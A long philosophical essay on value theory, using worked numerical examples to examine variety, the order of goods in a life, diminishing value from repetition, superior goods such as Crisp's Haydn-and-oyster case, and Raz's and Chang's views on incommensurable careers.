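Even if a radical theory is correct, it does not make every good on the list necessary. Suppose a life contains the four goods Parfit names, each worth 25 when the person enjoys it and nothing when she does not.

| What is missing | Value left | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0% |
| Knowledge | 75 | 25% |
| Enjoyment of, and desire for, all four goods | 0 | 100% |
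| All four goods, but not other pleasures | 0 | 100% |

All the value requires enjoyment or desire, but only some of it requires knowledge, since a person without knowledge can still love someone who loves her or delight in a landscape. Woodard separates the constituents of well-being from the factors that explain why something is a constituent. On Kagan's view there is usually one kind of constituent, enjoying something good, and two factors, the enjoyment and the goodness of what is enjoyed. Knowledge is only one of the things on the list that can supply the goodness.

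Parfit might mean that a person needs all four goods on his list, since he describes the good life as one of having knowledge, rational activity, mutual love *and* the awareness of beauty while wanting them. But he also says that there is no value in knowledge, rational activity, love *or* the awareness of beauty if they are entirely devoid of pleasure, which suggests that pleasure could give value to each of them separately. His argument against the hedonists supports only this weaker claim, because it concerns what happens to these goods without enjoyment and desire, not what happens to love without knowledge.

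Wolf's theory has the same structure. A meaningful life requires caring about something worth caring about, but a person with no interest in music can find meaning in philosophy, a garden or her children.

Some goods on the list might also need each other. Woodard mentions a possible theory on which knowledge and virtue each have some value alone and enormous value together. If each were worth 1 alone and the two were worth 100 together, losing either would remove 99 per cent of the value. He offers this only to show that a hybrid theory can combine two objective goods, and doesn't argue that knowledge and virtue are in fact related this way. To show that a life or a future would lose most of its value if any one of ten goods were missing, one would have to defend such a claim for each of the ten. The case for enjoyment would establish only one of these claims.

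## One excellent experience repeated: variety and order

A person could have and enjoy knowledge, love and beauty in exactly the same form every day. Nothing on Parfit's list would be missing. If the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments, a thousand such days are worth a thousand times as much as one, and it makes no difference whether a person's best days come first or last.

Brentano's general rule, that one thing is better than another only if it contains more good or less bad, seems to lead to the same conclusion. But philosophers associate two exceptions with him, both discussed in Chisholm's 1986 book on Brentano. According to the good of variety, different goods can be worth more together than repetitions of a single good. According to the good of progress, the same moments are worth more when they improve than when they decline. Brentano took the good to be what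 it is correct to love, and Dewalque (2019), in *Brentano's Case for Optimism*, writes that he also thought it wrong to consider a thing's value in isolation. Examining the moments one at a time would not reveal either exception.

### The duplicate painting

Carlson (2016) reports Chisholm's example of variety. Suppose that looking at a certain painting is better than listening to a certain piece of music. Chisholm claims that if we add to each the experience of looking at a second painting, identical to the first, the music and the painting together can be better than the two paintings.

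If the painting is worth 10 and the music 7, simple addition makes two viewings of the painting worth 20 and the painting plus the music worth 17. But if the second viewing adds only 5, the two viewings are worth 15, less than the mixed pair. This breaks Nebel's independence condition, because the painting is better than the music alone, but adding a viewing of the painting to each reverses their order. A smaller decline would not reverse it. If the second viewing adds 8, the two viewings are worth 18, still more than the mixed pair. So someone can value variety and still prefer repeating a great good to trying a lesser one.

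Lemos (2010), in *Summation, Variety, and Indeterminate Value*, argues that the importance of variety is a serious problem for theories that add values, and that plausible views about variety should make us reject certain arguments about which states have intrinsic value. If a tenth viewing of a painting adds almost nothing to a life, that may be only because nine others came before it. The first viewing may have been worth 10, so we can't infer from the tenth that looking at the painting has almost no value in itself.

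Lemos's other objection to adding values is about indeterminate value, a problem that Zimmerman tried to solve by adding ranges. Brülde and Haglund (2000) suspect that the problem is more general, and that any reasonable rule for combining well-being over time makes the value of a life unmeasurable, even if well-being at each moment can be measured.

### Lives that rise and fall

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) compares a life that begins with deprivation and struggle and ends with success and a peaceful retirement with one that begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Suppose the four stages of the rising life are worth 2, 4, 6 and 8, and those of the falling life 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both add up to 20, but Velleman thinks most people would judge the rising life to be better. His argument requires only that this judgement is reasonable to consider, even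 if it is wrong, whereas adding up the stages rules it out from the start.

Those who think a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments may suspect that people who prefer a life that improves are not imagining equal sums, perhaps because they assume that joys and sorrows are more intense in maturity. Velleman doubts this. He expects people to say they prefer such a life because it is better for a life to improve, not because the best retirement is better than the best childhood.

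Another defence is to change the values of the moments. Suppose a girl wants to become an astronaut and succeeds as an adult. If getting what she wanted benefits her when she wanted it, her success makes her childhood better, and a life of early hopes and late success has a larger sum than it seemed to. Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, objects that nobody would say she had a wonderful childhood because of something that happened years later. Velleman agrees that how well someone is doing at a moment depends on the facts of that moment, so anyone who shares their view cannot use this defence.

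Velleman also argues, borrowing a point from Connie Rosati, that adding would let a childhood permanently limit how good or bad a life could be. This argument is less convincing. If each year can be worth anything from −10 to +10, an eighty-year life can be worth from −800 to +800. After fifteen perfect years the minimum rises to −500, which would still be a terrible life. Velleman says that readers of a biography do not think its early chapters have set such a limit, but they may not notice a limit this loose.

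Velleman's strongest examples concern how the events in a life are related. Michael Slote had suggested that goods count for more when they come late in life. If the four stages have weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5, the rising life scores 23.4 and the falling life 16.6. Velleman replies that a politician who knew nothing else about his life would probably not care whether his ten years of success came in his thirties or his fifties. He would care whether they were the culmination of a long struggle or came before a collapse.

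Velleman thinks that two lives can differ in value as wholes even if they are equally good at every moment. In one, a politician's years of toil end in an election victory. In the other, he toils for the same years but then wins the lottery and gives up politics. On Velleman's view, the victory rewards the earlier years, while the lottery win makes them unnecessary. No system of weights can give these lives different totals, because the amounts of well-being and their order are the same. So his point goes beyond the idea that improvement is better than decline. He also thinks that some bad turns in a life may not be offset by any amount of extra well-being at particular moments.

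A later chapter with the same title, *Well-Being and Time*, argues instead that we should judge a life by adding its goods and subtracting its evils. On this view, no stage inherently counts for less than another, and the story matters only when it affects the person's experience. The lottery winner, for example, might feel bitter about his wasted years. Velleman stipulates that the two men are equally well off at every moment, but readers may find this hard to keep in mind, and may prefer the life of the politician who wins partly because they imagine the lottery winner is bitter.

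If order matters in itself, the loss from reversing it need not be large. If the rising pattern adds 3 to the sum of 20 and the falling pattern subtracts 3, reversing the order of the better life lowers its value from 23 to 17, or by 26 per cent. Velleman offers no figures.

### When each repetition is worth less

Repetition can do more damage than bad order. Suppose that hearing a certain quartet for the first time is worth *v*, and that each further hearing is worth a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, where *r* is less than 1. The total value of endless hearings is then

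*T* = *v* + *rv* + *r*²*v* + *r*³*v* + …

Multiplying every term by *r* gives the same series without its first term. So *T* − *rT* = *v*, and *T* = *v*/(1 − *r*). If *v* is 10 and *r* is 0.5, the total never exceeds 20, twice the value of the first hearing. The table compares this rule with one that gives every hearing its full value and one that makes the second hearing worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on.

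| Number of hearings | Every hearing worth 10 | Each worth half the one before | Worth 10, then a half, a third, a quarter of 10 … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 100 | 19.98 | 29.3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | just under 20 | 51.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | just under 20 | 143.9 |

The first column of values also gives the total for a listener who hears a new quartet every evening, each as good as the first. If the halving rule is correct, a listener who hears the same quartet every evening has 80 per cent less value after ten evenings and 99.8 per cent less after a thousand. So the share of value lost to repetition increases with the size of the whole.

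Declining value does not always limit the total, however. Under the rule in the last column, each repetition is worth less than the one before, but the total eventually exceeds any finite number. It grows so slowly that a million hearings are still worth less than fifteen new quartets.

The limit under a fixed fraction also depends heavily on the fraction. It is 20 if *r* is 0.5, 100 if *r* is 0.9, and 1,000 if *r* is 0.99. Nobody can tell by reflection whether a repeated experience keeps 98 or 99 per cent of its value, yet the limit is twice as high at 99 per cent. Indeterminate values are therefore a more serious problem here than in a simple sum, where a small uncertainty about each moment makes the total only slightly uncertain in proportion.

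### A listener who never tires

The obvious explanation for declining value is boredom, which Heathwood also mentions in the case of the identical days. Velleman's example of egg rolls helps to separate boredom from a loss of value as such. A second egg roll usually does a person less good than the first, but we can still add up the good that each one does. Likewise, if a listener enjoys the quartet less each evening, we can add up her declining enjoyments without supposing that any enjoyment counts for less because it came late.

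To test the explanation, imagine that Ana hears the same quartet every evening and enjoys the thousandth performance exactly as much as the first. If repetition is bad only because it bores people, the thousandth evening is worth 10, like all the others. If repetition itself reduces value, the thousandth evening is worth less, even though Ana could not tell the difference.

Under the halving rule, her tenth evening is worth about 0.02, so a slight itch worth −0.1 during that performance would make it better for her not to hear the quartet at all. This is very hard to believe when she enjoys the music as much as ever. The example therefore counts strongly against a steep decline, but less against a gentle one, because if *r* were 0.99 the tenth evening would still be worth about 9.1.

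Many people would still think that Ana's life lacks something, but much of the loss may be of knowledge, love and progress. If her days are exactly alike, she cannot learn a language, bring up a child or become a closer friend to anyone, since each of these would make her days differ. To test variety alone, suppose that Ana and Ben both forget each evening by the next morning and that neither learns anything. Ana always hears the same quartet, while Ben always hears a new one that is just as good. If Ben's life still seems better, the difference must come from variety itself. To me the difference seems small, and it is not obvious that there is one.

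Even a clear judgement in Ben's favour would not show that Ana's repetitions lose value. Perhaps every evening is worth 10 to each of them, and Ben's variety adds 20 per cent to his total. After a thousand evenings his life is worth 12,000 and hers 10,000. Her total stays 17 per cent below his however long they both live, but it has no limit, because each new evening still adds 10. So the good of variety, in the form that Chisholm discusses, is compatible with the value of repetition having a limit or having none.

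Velleman would not accept 10,000 without further argument. He thinks that judging how well off someone is at one moment leaves out how the value of that moment interacts with the value of others, so two equally good moments need not be twice as good as one. Saying that they are assumes that extra moments keep their full value, which needs a defence just as the halving rule does. He even holds that a cow's good moments do not add up to anything, because a cow cannot care about a sequence of moments. On that view, if Ana could not think of herself as lasting from one evening to the next, there would be no total to limit. But two days of pain seem worse for a cow than one, whether or not the cow can compare them.

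### From one quartet to a large future

Boredom also appears in an argument about the long-term future, and the case of Ana shows which premise that argument needs. If repetition is bad only because it bores people, a future of endless repetition could be terrible for people like us but no worse for people who never get bored. To limit the value of their future too, repeated goods must lose value even when no one is bored, and lose it fast enough that the total stops growing.

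The limit then depends on how many different kinds of good there are. Suppose that a future contains a million experiences, each worth 10 when new, and that the halving rule applies separately to each kind. If all the experiences are different, the future is worth 10 million. If there are only fifty kinds, it cannot be worth more than 1,000, a loss of 99.99 per cent. With half a million kinds, each experienced twice, it would be worth 7.5 million, a loss of only 25 per cent. So even under this severe rule, a future loses most of its value only when it has few kinds of experience relative to its total number of experiences.

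## Haydn and the oyster: goods that no amount of another can match

If the value of endless repetition has a limit, a finite amount of some better good may exceed it. Roger Crisp's story about a composer and an oyster allows such a comparison. Crisp (2003) repeats it from an earlier book in *Hedonism Reconsidered*. You are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you a choice of two. One is the life of Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and good company, and die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster that feels only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel, who has been trying to get rid of the oyster's life for ages, offers to make it as long as you like.

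Suppose a year of Haydn's life is worth 100 on average and a year of the oyster's 0.01. Haydn's 77 years are then worth 7,700, and the oyster's life reaches the same value after 770,000 years. If the oyster's pleasure were fainter, this would only take longer. So anyone who thinks that well-being is the sum of pleasure over time must prefer the oyster's life if it is long enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, some people accept this, but many say they would choose the human life over an oyster life of any length.

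### Pleasures of a higher quality

Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as in intensity and duration. He held that one pleasure is of higher quality than another if people who know both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other. His critics reply that he faces a dilemma. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, only intensity and duration seem to matter. If they are better because they are nobler, something other than pleasure is good, and Mill has abandoned hedonism.

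Crisp thinks a hedonist can escape this dilemma. He imagines a woman who has drunk ice-cold lemonade on a hot day and has recently finished *Pride and Prejudice*. She may say that she could never enjoy any amount of lemonade as much as she enjoyed the novel, because of its wit and its characters. These qualities explain why she enjoyed it so much, but on Crisp's account only the enjoyment makes it good for her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, similarly describe how a hedonist can hold that more pleasure is always better, but that no series of faint pleasures, however long, contains as much pleasure as an intense pleasure does.

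However, Mill's test supports a weaker claim than the story of the oyster requires. His judges refuse any quantity of the lower pleasure "which their nature is capable of", and Crisp's reader is thinking of lemonade within her own life, so neither comparison covers much more than a century of the lower pleasure. Someone who prefers the novel to a lifetime of lemonade might still prefer a million years of lemonade to the novel, and no judge has the experience to compare those two.

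In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Parfit compares a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, with a Drab Eternity, an endless life in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Each drab day would have some value for him, but he claims that no number of them could be as good for him as the century. James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), makes a similar claim about fifty years of close relationships, understanding, beauty and accomplishment, which he thinks outrank any number of years with only a small surplus of simple pleasure over pain. He thinks the simple pleasures don't lose value as they accumulate, but still never add up to the higher good.

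### Any amount, or enough

Griffin's claim is about fifty years, and it might not be true of a single afternoon. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz therefore distinguish two relations between goods, assuming that more of either good is always better than less:

- Strong superiority: one object of type A is better than any number of objects of type B.
- Weak superiority: for some number *m*, a whole made up of *m* objects of type A is better than any number of objects of type B.

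If one day of Haydn's life is better than any number of oyster days, a Haydn day is strongly superior to an oyster day. If it takes twenty years of Haydn's life to be better than any number of oyster days, a Haydn day is only weakly superior, though the twenty years, taken as a single object, are strongly superior. Both relations violate the Archimedean condition, which lengths satisfy because enough short rods laid end to end will always match a long one.

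Weak superiority can be less impressive than its name suggests. Suppose that each walk is worth 1, while the first firework display is worth 3 and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. The displays together are never worth more than 6, so seven walks are better than any number of displays. A walk is then weakly superior to a display, even though one display is better than one walk.

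### A dictionary or a ceiling

Strict priority is one way for a good to be superior. Dictionaries order words by their first letters, and by their second letters only when the first are the same. Likewise, one could rank lives by how much art, love and understanding they contain, and consider simple pleasures only to break ties. W. D. Ross ranked virtue and pleasure in roughly this way, placing virtue "at a point higher on the scale of value than pleasure ever reaches".

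Strict priority is hard to accept when the higher good comes in small amounts. It implies that a life with one extra minute of great music is better than an otherwise identical life with eighty more years of physical comfort. John Rawls, who introduced lexical orderings into his theory of justice, said that such an ordering "cannot be strictly correct". Broome (2025) says in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that Rawls regarded it as only an approximation because it makes value discontinuous, so that a tiny improvement can lift something past many others at once.

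Putting a ceiling on the total value of the lower good avoids this. Suppose that Haydn's life is worth 7,700 and that each further year of the oyster's life adds less than the one before, so that its total approaches 1,000 without reaching it. Haydn's life is strongly superior to the oyster's years, yet every value is an ordinary finite number. A few days of Haydn's life could still be worth less than a long oyster life.

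Numbers can sometimes represent strict priority too. Suppose that a life with *h* whole hours of music and *p* whole hours of simple pleasure scores *h* + *p*/(*p* + 1). The fraction is always less than 1, so no amount of pleasure can make up for the loss of an hour of music. But multiplying the fraction by 0.001 produces the same ranking. For a life with one hour of music and nine of pleasure, losing the music removes 53 per cent of the original score and 99.9 per cent of the modified one. The ranking gives no reason to prefer either figure, which is another reason why, under strict priority, losing the music removes no definite share of the life's value.

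A ceiling on the value of an oyster's life and strict priority for Haydn's lead to different rankings of gambles. If the ceiling is 1,000, a one-in-ten chance of Haydn's life and nothing otherwise is worth 770, so a long enough oyster life is better. Under strict priority, any chance of Haydn's life would be better than an oyster life of any length.

Jonathan Riley, a Mill scholar, argues that a hedonist cannot believe in a ceiling, because every unit of pleasure must contribute equally to a whole. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that ten equal units can each contribute a tenth of a whole's value even if adding the tenth unit raised the total by less than adding the second did. Their reply shows that hedonism is consistent with a ceiling, but it doesn't make the ceiling plausible for someone like Ana, who enjoys the thousandth performance of a quartet as much as the first.

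### Small steps from the top to the bottom

An intense pleasure could presumably become fainter by slight degrees until it was like the oyster's. Suppose its intensity falls from 100 to 99, then to 98, and so on down to 1. If the pleasure at 100 is superior to the pleasure at 1, it seems that there must be two neighbours, perhaps 57 and 56, one of which is superior to the other. It is hard to believe that two pleasures of nearly equal intensity could differ so greatly in value, and Jesper Ryberg concluded from this argument that there are no superior pleasures.

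Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities* (2005), show that the argument fails for strong superiority. In their example, a single object is worth 5, 3 or 2, depending on which of three types it is, and each further object of the same type adds half as much value as the one before.

| Type | One | Two | Three | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
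| C | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One A is better than any number of Cs, because 5 is above their limit of 4. But three Bs are better than one A, and three Cs are better than one B. So A is strongly superior to C, although A is not strongly superior to B, nor B to C.

Nine Cs are not better than one A, even though three Cs are better than one B and three Bs are better than one A. Replacing each of the three Bs with three Cs lowers the value of the whole from 5.25 to just under 4. This violates independence, the condition that replacing a part with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if independence holds, strong superiority between the ends of a sequence requires strong superiority between some pair of neighbours. Someone who believes in superiority but wants to avoid strong superiority between neighbours must therefore reject independence as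 well as the claim that values add up.

Weak superiority is different, because if the good at the top of a sequence is even weakly superior to the good at the bottom, some good in the sequence must be weakly superior to the one just below it. Suppose that A is not weakly superior to B, nor B to C. Then for any number of As, some number of Bs is at least as good, and some number of Cs is at least as good as those Bs. So no number of As is better than every number of Cs, which means that A is not weakly superior to C. The same reasoning applies to a sequence of any length and does not rely on independence. In the table, two As are better than any number of Bs, and two Bs are better than any number of Cs.

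The proof assumes that any two wholes can be compared and that "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Some philosophers deny this, as the comparison of three populations will show.

### Four and a half centuries of ecstasy

To see how strange the break between neighbouring intensities would be, suppose that the first year at intensity 100 is worth 100, the first year at 99 is worth 99, and so on. Each further year at the same intensity is worth 99 per cent as much as the year before.

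| Intensity | First year | A hundred years | Limit for an endless life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 6,340 | 10,000 |
| 99 | 99 | 6,276 | 9,900 |
| 63 | 63 | 3,994 | 6,300 |
| 1 | 1 | 63 | 100 |

The Century of Ecstasy is much better than the Drab Eternity, and better than any life at intensity 63 or below, however long. But 459 years at intensity 100 are worth slightly more than 9,900, a value that no number of years at intensity 99 can exceed. It seems incredible that 459 years could be better than a billion years that are 1 per cent less intense.

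One response is to conclude that no pleasure is even weakly superior to another. Another is to accept the break but deny that weak superiority is a radical difference in value, since the billion years fall short by only about one point in 9,900. In 2005, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz said they could not agree on which response was right. Ten years later, they suggested that the answer may depend on the good. They thought it might be counterintuitive for one pleasure to be weakly superior to another that is only slightly less intense, but less so for goods such as achievement.

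Most of the strangeness in this example comes from the ceiling, not the sequence. By the 459th year, another year of ecstasy adds only about 1 point, the same as the first drab year, and by the thousandth it adds less than a hundredth of a point. Anyone who can believe this, even though the person's ecstasy never fades, should have little trouble with the comparison between 100 and 99.

Griffin would not accept the figures in the table, because he thinks that simple pleasures can keep their value while enough of a higher good still outranks any amount of them, which is weak superiority. Jensen (2008), in *Millian superiorities and the repugnant conclusion*, shows that these claims conflict. If values add up, weak superiority collapses into strong superiority, and if they do not, he argues, weak superiority is not a radical difference in value. Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient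 for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves the collapse assuming only that all wholes are comparable, that the ranking is transitive, and that it satisfies a weaker independence condition than the one Jensen used.

Suppose that a million oyster years are at least as good as one year of Haydn's life. We can take fifty years of Haydn's life and replace them, one at a time, with a million oyster years each. By independence, no replacement makes the whole worse, so fifty million oyster years are at least as good as fifty years of Haydn's life. Therefore, if fifty years of Haydn's life are better than any number of oyster years, so is a single year, and the same reasoning applies to a single minute. Someone who thinks this is true of fifty years but not of a minute must reject independence.

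### Populations and shrinking steps

The debate about these sequences has recently focused on populations. If we add up well-being, a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better than many excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016) he tries to avoid it by defending a strong form of lexical superiority. His opponent's argument has a premise that he finds plausible, that for any population with good lives, there is a larger one that would be better although everyone in it is slightly worse off. Repeating this step seems to lead to lives barely worth living. Parfit thought we could plausibly reject the premise only if comparisons between populations are imprecise, so that one population can be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly equal to another.

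Broome argues that Parfit did not need to reject anything, because the premise allows the drops in well-being to shrink. Well-being might fall from 100 to 90, then to 85, 82.5 and so on, halving the drop each time. Each population would be better than the one before, but well-being would never fall below 80. To reach very low well-being, we need the stronger premise that enough extra people can always make up for a drop of some fixed size, such as one point. Broome thinks people confuse the two premises. This is like thinking that because an arrow in flight always has some distance left to travel, there must be a fixed distance that it always has left.

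He is right that Parfit's premise does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion. But a hundred steps of one point would still lead from excellent lives to lives barely worth living, and at some step no number of extra people could make up for the loss of a single point. Broome accepts this and sees no reason for discomfort once we recognise that a ceiling is possible. He also points out that the break need not fall at any special level of well-being, because its position depends on the starting population. In the ecstasy example, similarly, an endless life can match a century at intensity 100 only if its intensity is at least 64, but to match 459 years it needs an intensity above 99.

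Other philosophers try to explain why the break is so hard to locate. Teruji Thomas compares the sequence to removing grains from a heap of sand one at a time, and concludes that "better than" is vague, just as "heap" is. Broome replies that similar puzzles arise without vagueness. In a row of coins, each might be heavier than the next by too little for any scale to detect. If one coin is above the average weight, it seems that the next must be too, yet this stops being true at a precise point in the row.

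Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that at some step the larger population is only almost better, because it is incomparable with the one before. Broome objects that we could raise the larger population's well-being until it was definitely better, and then adjust the rest of the sequence. The suggestion blocks every sequence only if, at some step, no increase in numbers would make the larger population better. Broome argues that this can happen only where there is already a ceiling.

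Allowing for incomparability weakens what one has to believe about the break. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove, without assuming that all wholes are comparable, that if the top of a sequence is weakly superior to the bottom, then for some pair of neighbours, no number of the lesser good is better than a certain number of the greater. That number of the greater good need not be better than every number of the lesser, because the two may be incomparable. It is easier to accept that a billion years at intensity 99 are not better than 459 years at intensity 100 than to accept that they are worse.

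### Losing the higher good and losing the lower

Suppose that a future contains great art and mild bodily pleasure, and that art has strict priority. Then no amount of pleasure could make up for losing the art, but one extra minute of art would more than make up for losing all the pleasure.

If the lower good's value has a ceiling, the losses depend on how far the higher good's value exceeds it. The table assumes that the values of Haydn's life and the oyster's pleasure can be added together, and that the pleasure's value has nearly reached its ceiling.

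| Haydn's life | Ceiling on the oyster's pleasure | Share lost without Haydn's life | Share lost without the oyster's pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,700 | 1,000 | 89% | 11% |
| 1,001 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

Haydn's life is strongly superior in both rows, but in the bottom row losing it is hardly worse than losing the pleasure. Superiority therefore does not guarantee that the higher good accounts for most of the total value. Because the values add up, the two losses cannot both be more than half of the total.

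Two goods cannot each be superior to the other. If some amount of art is better than any amount of friendship, then no amount of friendship is better than every amount of art. In a future with five kinds of good, at most one can be superior to all the rest, and the ranking could show only the loss of that good to be decisive.

People may still feel that each of the five goods is irreplaceable, and they can be right even if none of them accounts for most of the value. Suppose that the value of each good approaches a ceiling of 20 and that the values add up. The complete future is then worth nearly 100, and a future without friendship can never be worth more than 80, however much knowledge, enjoyment, freedom and variety it contains. Whichever good is missing, no amount of the other four can make up for it, but only about 20 per cent of the value is lost.

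Superiority can also depend on the starting point, as Broome and Rabinowicz explain in an appendix to *Millian Superiorities*. Food may be superior to entertainment for someone who is starving, and entertainment superior to food for someone with plenty to eat. Each of the five goods might likewise be superior to the others in a future that lacked it. These claims are consistent, and they follow from multiplying the levels of the goods, because when knowledge is at zero only more knowledge can raise the product. But they do not rank the goods from higher to lower, and choosing Haydn's life over an oyster life of any length does not support them, since someone who makes that choice need not think that Haydn lost much by never feeling the oyster's faint pleasure.

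## A legal or a musical career: goods without a common measure

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), considers a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, but they do not seem exactly equal either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, if they were equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be.

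If Raz is right, no pair of numbers can represent how good the two careers are, because either two numbers are equal or one is larger. The share of value lost when an element is missing is a ratio of such numbers, so that share may not always exist.

### No unit and no ranking

Two options are incommensurable if there is no common unit for measuring their value. Philosophers usually call them incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Raz and others use the two words interchangeably, but we can often rank things without a unit. For example, oatmeal may clearly be a better breakfast than cereal even though nobody can say how much better.

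A difference in kind does not prevent ranking either. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, imagines Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Music and sculpture have no common unit of measurement, but Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi. So showing that two goods are very different is not enough to show that they are incomparable.

Chang also holds that we always compare things in some respect. "Mozart is better than Michelangelo" is incomplete until we know whether the speaker means creativity, spelling or chess. With careers, the respect might be goodness as a career, which may just be a list including pay, interesting work and time for one's family. The lawyer may clearly be better paid than the clarinettist even if their careers are incomparable overall.

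### The small-improvement argument

Chang gives this name to an argument that Ronald de Sousa introduced and Raz later used. Applied to Raz's example, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the extra $1,000 is not better than the musical career.
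4. So the original legal career is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the musical career.

If two things are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. If two bags of flour weigh the same, a spoonful added to one makes it heavier than the other. The extra $1,000 does not make one career better than the other, so the careers were not equally good.

Perhaps one career is better and we just can't tell, since nobody knows how thirty years in an orchestra would turn out. Chang replies with an example. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant jasmine tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. Jeff McMahan suggested that you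 might have forgotten the coffee by the time you drank the tea, and Chang answers that you could compare two dresses hanging side by side instead.

This reply shows at most that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. For careers, where people have less authority, Chang offers a more abstract version of the argument. Suppose that the legal career would be worse than the musical one at a salary of $30,000 and better at $500,000, and that a single dollar can never take it from worse to better. Then at some salary in between it is neither better nor worse. It cannot be exactly as good at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better.

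Someone who believes in exact ties will reject the claim about the dollar, since if two careers are exactly tied, an extra dollar makes one of them better. But it is hard to believe that a life in law overtakes a life in music at an exact salary. A more worrying objection is that the argument works like the puzzle about the heap of sand, and that no dollar seems to matter only because "better" is vague.

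### Broome's explanation by vagueness

*Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome 1997) compares an adventurous career with a secure one at different levels of income. If the income is very high, the secure career is better, and if it is very low, the adventurous career is better. Between these there may be a zone with no determinate answer. Raz holds that in this zone it is false that either career is better and false that they are equal. Broome thinks it is neither true nor false that the secure career is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

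Vagueness could produce Raz's pattern. Suppose that only pay and fulfilment matter. The legal career scores 8 for pay and 4 for fulfilment, the musical career scores 4 and 8, and the better-paid legal career scores 8.2 and 4. The word "better" leaves open how much weight pay should have, within a range from 40 to 60 per cent.

| Weight given to pay | Legal career | Better-paid legal career | Musical career |
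|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.4 | 6.52 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 6 | 6.1 | 6 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 5.68 | 6.4 |

The better-paid legal career beats the original on every weighting, but neither legal career beats the musical one on every weighting. According to a widely held theory of vagueness, a statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. It is then true that the extra pay improves the legal career, but for each legal career, it is neither true nor false that it is better than the musical one. It is still true that the legal career is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the musical one, because one of these holds on every weighting. On this account, the small-improvement argument fails at its first premise, that neither career is better.

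Broome also argues that Raz's view can't be right, using what he calls the collapsing principle. If it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. He gives the example of naming a suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose there are two candidates, Exe and Wye. The claim that Wye is the greater of the two is false, but the opposite claim, in favour of Exe, is not false. The suburb should plainly go to Exe, and Broome thinks this could be plain only if Exe were greater.

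Suppose that Raz is right about the zone and that its upper edge is blurred. At an income on the blurred edge, it is false that the adventurous career is better, and neither true nor false that the secure career is better. The collapsing principle then implies that the secure career is better, which contradicts the supposition that the edge is blurred at that income. Raz's zone must therefore have sharp edges. Broome finds this implausible and concludes that the whole zone is a zone of vagueness.

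The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) calls it dubious. Broome finds one of its consequences paradoxical. Even on his view, there is an income at which "the secure career is better" stops being true. He accepts this as the lesser evil because the statement does not go straight from true to false. But his explanation could still hold without the principle. *Incommensurability as vagueness* (Elson 2017) argues, without using the principle, that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these cases. If the principle is dropped, the case for vagueness depends on how well it fits the examples, and Raz's view remains possible.

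### Chang's fourth relation

Chang claims that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good, because they can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. She thinks many hard cases involve this relation rather than vagueness or incomparability. If she is right, the usual definition of "incomparable" wrongly includes things that are on a par.

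Chang's chaining argument assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they were not equally creative. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imagined bad sculptor, because Mozart was clearly more creative. Between Talentlessi and Michelangelo we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last in a single respect. Chang finds it hard to believe that such a small change could make two very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before. If it never does, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither was more creative and they were not equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them.

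Chang accepts that the principle about small changes has exceptions. Suppose that we cannot weigh one person's well-being against another's, and that one situation is better than another only if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. If you have 10 and I have 9 in one situation, and you have 9 and I have 10 in a second, the two are incomparable. But if your 9 in the second rises to 10, the second becomes better than the first, so a change of one point has made them comparable. Chang therefore limits her argument to cases in which we can balance one respect against another. Raz's defenders can reply that the rewards of law and music cannot be balanced in this way. Chang answers that hard cases do not seem to fall under any general rule like the one about well-being, but she leaves the question to be settled case by case.

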